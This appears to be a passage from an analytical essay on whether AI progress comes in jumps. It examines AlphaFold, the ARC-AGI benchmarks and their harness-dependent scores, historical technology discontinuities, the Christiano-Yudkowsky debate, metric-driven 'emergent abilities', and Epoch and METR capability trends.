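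He compared AlphaFold 2 to reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012, which again suggests a lead of eight years, and rejected the popular comparison with AlexNet. He thought the closer parallel to AlexNet was the 2016 work of Xu's group, which first showed that deep networks could substantially improve structure prediction. He saw the 2018 AlphaFold as progress of a familiar kind but faster, with roughly two contests' worth of improvement in one.

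Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus were also surprised mainly by the timing. From early 2019, they put the probability of a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031 at more than 80%. AlphaFold 2 did not strictly meet the question's definition of a breakthrough.

### How quickly other groups caught up

The first AlphaFold's lead lasted less than two years. By the 2020 contest, other research groups had passed its 2018 performance, and automatic servers, some of them public, roughly matched it. They did so even though DeepMind had not released its code and had published the full details only many months after the 2018 contest.

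AlphaFold 2's lead also began to shrink quickly. In 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, a deep learning system that drew on the ideas DeepMind had outlined. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the group reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's. That result did not come from a new blind contest, but it suggests that knowing which design worked mattered at least as much as DeepMind's computing power.

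After 2020, predictions for single proteins had too little room for improvement to show whether the faster rate would have continued. Predictions for protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, had improved little between 2018 and 2020 and could still get much better. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that the success rate for predicting a complex's overall fold and the surfaces where its chains meet rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, largely because teams built a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes into their own systems.

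## ARC-AGI puzzles: from hand-written program search to reasoning models

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles meant to test how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Its organisers have twice released a harder version as AI systems caught up with the old one, whereas CASP has set the same basic task since 1994. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version in December 2024, compared with 5% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. But a specialised system had reached 53.6% earlier that month, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, run at medium effort, scored about the same as that system.

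### A search over hand-written operations

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a test grid and get every cell right. Suppose a three-by-three grid has a red cell in the top left corner and a blue cell in the centre, and in the second grid both have dropped to the bottom of their columns. In the next pair, a green cell drops from the top right corner to the bottom right. If the test grid has a yellow cell at the top of the middle column, the answer has that cell at the bottom of the column.

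The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program, Icecuber, used no machine learning at all. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, describe how it works:

1. It applies 142 hand-written operations to the input grid and stores the results.
2. It applies the operations again to those results, and so on. Three operations in a row already allow about 2.9 million sequences.
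3. It looks for a result that matches the example outputs. If nothing matches exactly, it layers several partial results to get as close as it can.

The program would solve the puzzle above at the first step if it had an operation that drops cells to the bottom. If nobody has written the operation a puzzle needs, a longer search may not help.

Icecuber solved 20% of the contest's hidden puzzles but 40% of the puzzles in the harder public set. Its developer had chosen its operations after solving 200 puzzles by hand, half of them from that set, according to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022). The hidden puzzles also seem to have been more difficult.

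Learned methods did much worse at first, because each puzzle has its own rule and only a handful of examples. GPT-4 solved 8% of the harder public puzzles with three attempts at each. Adding GPT-4 and another partly learned system to Icecuber raised the number solved from 160 to 161 out of 400. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on the hidden puzzles had risen only to about 34% by early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020.

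Lack of effort may explain some of the delay, since the prize money was $20,000 in 2020 and $1.1 million in 2024. The winning score also understated what the 2020 methods could do collectively. Between them, the teams had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by some form of exhaustive search.

### The entries of 2024

The best contest entries of 2024 used test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the system briefly trains its network on that puzzle's examples, usually with rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies added as extra training data. In one MIT experiment, this made a language model six times as accurate. A team called MindsAI scored 55.5% on the hidden puzzles. The ARChitects scored 53.5% but won the prize because they published their code. Their programs had to finish 100 puzzles in under 12 hours on a single graphics card, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

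The contests had reused the same 100 hidden puzzles since 2020 and given teams about 10,000 scores on them, so entries could have become tuned to that set. But the ARChitects' system scored 56.0% on a second hidden set that the organisers added in 2024, which suggests that tuning contributed little to its result.

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, built a search around Claude Sonnet 3.5, a commercial language model, without changing the model itself. His software asked the model to write short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model revise the best ones, producing up to 500 programs per puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the model scored 14% on its own and 53.6% with this search.

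### Baselines for o3

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of a preview version with two amounts of computing. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing. The extra computing nearly halved the errors, but each doubling of computing added only about 1.6 points on average.

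ARC Prize now puts the cost at $26 per puzzle for the first run and $4,560 for the second, compared with about $5 to pay a person. These estimates have changed a lot. Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000. The first estimate for the cheaper setting on the 400 public puzzles, which Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, was $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens (short pieces of text). ARC Prize later assumed about $600 per million, then $80, for the same number of tokens.

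The next table compares the cheaper o3 run with several possible baselines.

| Baseline | Score | o3 preview's lead | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 70.7 points | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 on its own | 14% | 61.7 points | 72% |
| Icecuber, 2020 | 17.0% | 58.7 points | 71% |
| Berman's search with Claude | 53.6% | 22.1 points | 48% |
| ARChitects | 56.0% | 19.7 points | 45% |

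ARC Prize called the result a "step-function increase" and compared it with the four years OpenAI's models had taken to go from 0% to 5%. At that rate, a gain of 70.7 points would have taken 57 years. The comparison is reasonable for judging general-purpose language models, except that o3 had trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the training helped.

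The fair baseline for the benchmark's record is one of the specialised systems, because their builders had also prepared for these puzzles. o3's lead over them is still large, though the ARChitects had far less computing power. ARC Prize also mentions that a large ensemble of contest entries could reach 81% on the other hidden set, above the cheaper o3 run. If that figure counts every puzzle that any entry solved, as the 49% for 2020 did, it overstates what a working system could achieve, because such a system would also have to choose the right answer.

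Here is o3's lead over Berman's system, measured in years of earlier progress, on the raw scale and on the logarithm of the error rate. The two results came at almost the same time, so there is almost no elapsed time to subtract.

| Earlier trend in the best score | 75.7%, raw | 75.7%, log | 87.5%, raw | 87.5%, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to early 2024 (20% to 34%) | 6.3 | 13 | 9.7 | 27 |
| During 2024 (34% to 55.5%) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

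On the logarithmic scale, o3 passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold if the trend includes only results from before 2024. As with AlphaFold 2, most of the apparent lead disappears when the trend includes the faster progress other teams had just begun to make. However, a single year is little data for a trend.

OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the preview. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. This was roughly the accuracy of the best specialised systems of 2024, but users did not have to build a search or train a network for each puzzle.

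Specialised systems later overtook the cheaper preview run as well. In 2025 Berman reported in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that a new version of his search reached 79.6% for $8.42 per puzzle. He called it 25 times as efficient as o3, using the estimate that o3 cost $200 per puzzle. If o3 cost $26, his search would be about three times as efficient.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025, keeping the coloured grids but making the rules harder to find. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. Chollet and colleagues tested older systems on both versions.

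| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects, 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |

"ARC-AGI-2: A New Challenge for Frontier AI Reasoning Systems" treats scores under 5% as noise. Hand-written search and reasoning models both scored below that, so the test could not distinguish them. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people, but people solved only 66% of the test grids they tried.

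Scores then climbed quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle. The best score was 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July. The February result was 47 points above Opus 4.5's score but 31 above Poetiq's, so a good part of the jump again comes from the choice of baseline.

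Some of the rise in scores may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a Gemini model that correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, which is widely available online, but not how much that data raised its score. ARC Prize also suspects that laboratories have trained models on huge numbers of generated puzzles, deliberately or not.

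### Games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the system the rules or the goal, and it has to discover them by acting. The score for each completed level compares the number of actions the system took with the median for people who finished it:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

A cap stops one very efficient level from dominating the score, and later levels count for more. The ratio of human actions to the system's actions is squared, so a system that takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, and one that takes four times as many scores about 6%. A system could therefore finish every game and still score below 10%. Squaring also makes scores rise more steeply as systems improve, because halving the number of actions quadruples the score.

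At release the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Models that worked out a game's rules generally played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see.

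The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discarded the private reasoning of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter harness does both with Astra.

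ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

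Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter, and a full run also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness by 34 points.

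A widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes scores from two different harnesses, according to the same article. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The adapter roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If it did the same on the hidden games, Sol would have scored about 22%. That is a crude guess, but Astra's lead would be large in either harness.

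Astra's 99.9% was 70 points above July's record of 30.16%, a rise that took six weeks. Just over half of it, 37 points, came from changing the harness. The other 33 points, gained in the Standard harness, put Astra about three months ahead of the trend at the average pace between March and July. The full 70 points would have put it eight months ahead.

Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objected that the higher score relied on software that rival developers cannot use. The score is therefore a poor basis for ranking companies. It is a better guide to what customers get, since OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in its products, and neither setting contains advice about the games.

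A harness written for particular games may not help on others. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. If an independent test confirmed this on the hidden games, it would mean that July's models were already close to Astra's level and that much of September's jump came from the software around the model.

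### Benchmarks that start near zero

ARC Prize deliberately picks tasks that are "relatively easy for humans, yet hard, or impossible, for AI". Selecting tasks this way can make the same improvement look larger on a chart. In a hypothetical case, the best system solves 600 of 1,000 puzzles, and the 400 it fails become a new benchmark. That system scores 60% on the full collection and zero on the new benchmark. If the next system solves the same 600 puzzles plus 100 more, it gains 10 points on the full collection but 25 on the new benchmark.

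ARC Prize designed its puzzles to resist known methods, though it did not filter them quite this mechanically. It wrote the second version to resist the exhaustive searches that had worked on the first. Before finishing the third, it ran a trial contest with three hidden games. A small network that learned which actions changed the picture scored 12.58% in that contest. For the final games, ARC Prize aimed to reject levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though it allowed some easy opening levels.

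A score near zero at launch is therefore weak evidence of how capable AI systems are in general, and the steep rise that follows is partly due to the test's starting difficulty. The rise still reflects new abilities, because later models have to solve games that earlier ones could not. But a model that understands half of a game's rules may score the same as one that understands none, so these tests can miss years of gradual improvement, much as neural translation improved for some time before it beat the record.

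## What past jumps imply for future AI progress

People who expect AI to advance in leaps often cite AlexNet and AlphaFold 2, and people who expect gradual progress cite the steady trends around them. Both arguments rest on the same three premises:

1. When a new method replaced an old one, scores jumped (or didn't).
2. Future advances in AI will resemble those replacements.
3. A jump in a benchmark score reflects a similar jump in what systems can do.

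Even if all three hold, they support forecasts only about individual benchmarks, not about whether AI in general is speeding up or whether AI systems that do AI research will speed it up further.

### How often technologies jump

Most of the method changes in speech, image recognition and translation put their fields one to seven years ahead of the earlier trend. AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's o3 look much further ahead only when the trend leaves out the faster progress just before them. But these are a few famous cases from AI, and a larger sample gives a better idea of how unusual jumps are.

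AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Ten events each caused a robust jump equal to at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge. Another five caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Only two of the trends were in AI, image recognition and chess. Neither AlexNet nor any chess program was among the fifteen events, although the chess record runs from 1984 to 2018.

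Because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps, the share with at least one large robust jump, 12 of 38, is a loose upper bound for technologies in general. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

These counts are hard to turn into a forecast. Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend, and they made up 1.4% of new data points. For a benchmark whose record is broken five times a year for ten years, counting by years gives about a 1% chance of at least one large jump, while counting by records gives about 51%. The 1% figure is probably too low, because some of the trends include centuries when hardly anyone was working on the problem. The 51% figure is probably too high, because a field that breaks its record every few months usually does so by small amounts.

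Jumps have also been more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns. These averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the earlier record was around one mile. Its builders wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted poor accuracy and a small shell to do it. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun years earlier without anyone wanting one. A benchmark score is closer to a single feature than to overall usefulness, so benchmarks may jump more often than AI's general abilities do.

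Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. ImageNet fits this pattern because errors kept falling quickly for three years after AlexNet, although its jump was too small to count. The researchers made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking. If the pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

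### Gradual progress that a record hides

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. That year two British airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew across nonstop in a modified bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

The Atlantic speed record jumped because it reflected 16 years of increases in aircraft speed all at once. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners averaged by about 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But the first aircraft flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles, so faster aircraft didn't affect the record until they could fly that far.

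The range requirement was essential. If a new method overtakes an old one just by improving faster, the record gets steeper but need not jump much. For example, if the old method gained one point a year and the new one gained five, the record would rise by five points a year instead of one after the new method took the lead.

| Year | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 |
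| New method | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Record if the new method can compete throughout | 64 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Record if it can compete only from year 8 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 80 | 85 |

In the third row, the new method is four years ahead of the old trend when it first takes the record. In the last row, the same method is 12 years ahead at that point, which would count as a moderate discontinuity. The method improves at the same rate in both rows.

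Neural translation was closer to the third row, because researchers published its scores while it was still losing, so its progress was easy to find even though it was missing from the record. Something closer to the last row can happen when people won't use a system until it can do a whole job. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough in every situation for regulators to allow them, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly. But new technology often helps people before it replaces them, as computer navigation helped drivers long before computers could drive, and this makes the improvement more gradual.

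Jumps of this kind can be predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must reach roughly 7,000 knots early on. The first missile to cross was therefore certain to break the transatlantic speed record by a huge margin. This could have been predicted from the gradual rise in rocket speeds, but not from the Atlantic record alone.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

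In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated whether AI's largest effects would arrive gradually. They disagreed mainly about the second premise, that future advances will resemble past ones.

Christiano thought that important inventions usually begin as poor prototypes and need years of work before they matter. Large jumps happen mostly where few people are working. In a big industry, competitors have already taken the easy gains, so one clever idea rarely puts anyone far ahead. He expected AI to become such an industry, with enormous investment, well before it could transform the world. He predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

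Go was a difficult case for Christiano. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano thought that extra hardware explained at least two of those years, and that DeepMind's way of rating programs exaggerated the gap. His best guess was still that it was about ten years ahead, up from the six he had suggested earlier in the conversation.

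He didn't think this refuted his view, because individual programmers and small teams had written most Go programs before a wealthy laboratory took an interest. That explanation is reasonable, but the rule is hard to apply in advance, because whether a field looks crowded depends on how broadly one defines it. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies were already investing billions in better software, yet hardly anyone was building a system like AlphaGo.

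Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, supported Christiano by arguing that when thousands of people contribute to a technology, their separate advances tend to average out into a fairly smooth trend. He allowed for exceptions, and thought fields were especially likely to pass milestones during periods of unusually easy progress, such as the move of neural networks onto graphics processors that produced AlexNet. But he expected most milestones to come at other times, and few to depend on an algorithm with no weaker predecessors.

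Christiano also offered evidence against his own view. He read the 2017 paper that introduced transformers as showing a gain equivalent to using about 100 times as much computing for English-to-German translation and about ten times as much for English-to-French. This was more than he would have expected on his view, and he counted AlphaFold as evidence against it too. He answered that such gains shrink as a field grows. By 2021, he would have been surprised if a new translation method had matched the best existing system with a tenth of the computing.

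### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden change

Yudkowsky's central argument was that small technical differences can have enormous effects. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. Suppose each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. After n generations, one starting neutron has become:

neutrons = kⁿ

An engineer could reasonably describe a reactor with k = 0.999 and one with k = 1.001 as almost the same design. After 10,000 generations, the first would have about 0.00005 neutrons for each one it started with, and the second would have about 22,000.

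He made a similar point about human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain structures as people, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon, so a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. He expected the first really powerful AI to be an odd prototype from outside the main line of investment, like the Wright brothers' aircraft.

Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to build things, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as possible. He therefore expected intermediate systems to be worth a lot. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because human evolution still shows that a fairly small change in design can produce a very wide range of new abilities.

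In the reactor analogy, k may itself rise slowly. Christiano argued that before any AI system could improve itself beyond recognition in a day, an earlier one could do it in a month, and a still earlier one in years. The disagreement is then about how long AI would spend near the threshold, which past benchmark scores do not show.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that ship sizes and bridge lengths were more than very weak evidence about AI. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI forecasting, replied that the AI Impacts sample addressed the narrower question of how often one idea beats the previous best by a wide margin when people put a lot of resources into improving something. This defence seems fair, but it makes the sample less useful for predicting AI's effects than for predicting its test scores. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump around AGI convincing, though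 it treated the question as open. That assessment assumed a very low base rate of jumps, based on about five verified cases, and the group later found more.

### Trends that people find afterwards

Yudkowsky also objected to the evidence for smooth progress. Someone who knows how events turned out can usually find a measure that rose steadily towards them. He did not remember anyone in the field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat the top professionals. Skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, whom it beat in 2016. (Yudkowsky admitted that he had not disagreed with them at the time.)

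Christiano answered that his Go trend came from a chart that already existed in 2014. He also offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity Yudkowsky chose, such as benchmark scores or the economic value of coding assistants. They struggled to find a bet. Yudkowsky also expected most existing trends to hold for the next few years, and he thought some would break upwards but didn't claim to know which. That view is hard to refute, but a surprise also provides little evidence for it.

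AlphaFold 2 supports part of Yudkowsky's objection, because an analyst who already knows the result can choose a trend that makes its lead look small. But an analyst can just as easily create a jump in hindsight, for example by leaving syntax-based systems out of the record of machine translation results. The only real protection against both is to choose the metric and the trend before the result comes in, which almost nobody did for the famous cases.

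### Scores that turn steady progress into a jump

The third premise, that benchmark jumps reflect jumps in ability, can be false because the scoring rule alone can produce a jump. Around 2022, researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", skills that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the metric.

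Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and exact-match scoring gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then:

exact-match score = p¹⁰

The table shows what happens if p rises by ten points a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
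| Five-digit answers right | 3.1% | 7.8% | 16.8% | 32.8% | 59.0% | 100% |
| Ten-digit answers right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

The model seems to make almost no progress on ten-digit answers for two years and then improves very quickly. By AI Impacts' method, the final 65-point gain is 6.5 years ahead of the average pace of the first five years. The same model is exactly on trend throughout when measured by digits.

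Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they replaced exact match with a metric that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two metrics, either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. In image networks, they produced apparently sudden abilities by choosing a strict enough metric.

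Strict scores are sometimes the right measure, however. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten reaches the wrong person, and a program with one serious mistake may not run. For someone who needs complete answers, the ten-digit row is the relevant one, and the model does become useful quite suddenly. The smoother measure is still useful as an early warning. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because it may be clear only afterwards which partial-credit measure mattered.

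Small gains in reliability can also have large effects on long tasks. If a system completes each step of a task with probability p, then the number of steps it can finish half the time is:

steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing about 138. Halving the error rate per step therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point.

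Economic measures may be smoother than either kind of score. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gun would probably cost much more, and value for money would rise less abruptly than bullet speed. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. According to AI Impacts, they were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. The evidence on their cost is weak, though, and developers can spend in advance to reach a threshold only if they know about it.

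### Is AI in general speeding up?

A jump on one benchmark may reflect a new method, strict scoring or a change of software. An index that combines many benchmarks averages out most of these effects, so it is less useful for finding jumps but better for measuring the overall pace of progress.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes such an index. The best score on it has risen faster since April 2024, with no single large step. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the new rate at roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. The pace has since stayed about the same. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score went from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

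A faster rate of progress can matter more than a sudden jump. If progress is 90% faster, the field moves another 0.9 years ahead of its old trend each year. After three years it would be 2.7 years ahead, close to a reasonable estimate of AlexNet's lead, even if no single result looked like a breakthrough.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a length of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

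This also looks like a steeper slope, but the measurement is close to its upper limit. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Above that level, its data could not distinguish between a sudden leap, steady growth, and a slowdown.

Better algorithms may also produce gains that are hard to see at first. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's effect. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from the literature that other innovations accounted for less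 than another tenfold.

Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grew with the amount of computing. Including this effect, the researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, though part of that figure is extrapolated from their experiments to much larger models. For example, a new design might be twice as efficient as the old one at some scale, with its advantage doubling for every tenfold increase in computing. With a thousand times the computing, it would be 16 times as efficient without any change to the design.

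In a 2021 exchange, Christiano said he believed that a well-maintained LSTM needed only about three times as much computing as a transformer to model language equally well. Yudkowsky doubted this and suspected that LSTMs would stop improving at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues' results are closer to Yudkowsky's view on this point, since they found that the gap widens with scale. But it widens gradually, so a laboratory that increased its computing in small steps would see the transformer's lead grow steadily, while one that skipped several steps might see an apparent jump. In both cases, a small experiment could understate a method's importance.

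### AI systems that do AI research

The cases from speech recognition to protein folding provide almost no evidence about what happens when AI systems improve AI, because people did the research in all of them. The nearest exception is NAS, the language-model design found by an automated search. But people set the limits of that search, so the fact that a tuned LSTM beat the design is very weak evidence about systems that can choose and run their own experiments.

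The argument for feedback is that each improvement in AI makes the next one easier. AI Impacts responds that such feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a specific reason. That is a sensible starting point, but measurements of how much AI systems speed up research would be far better evidence.

Christiano and Shulman both expected feedback to accelerate progress greatly, even though they doubted that a single leap would start it. In Christiano's most extreme plausible version, AI's output doubles once a year for several years while people do most of the work. Then AI takes over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the whole series after the last one-year doubling would fit into a single year:

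6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Physical limits would stop the series well before the end, but no step is a discontinuity because each doubling is only somewhat faster than the last. AI Impacts acknowledges that growth like this could still feel much like a jump to the people living through it.
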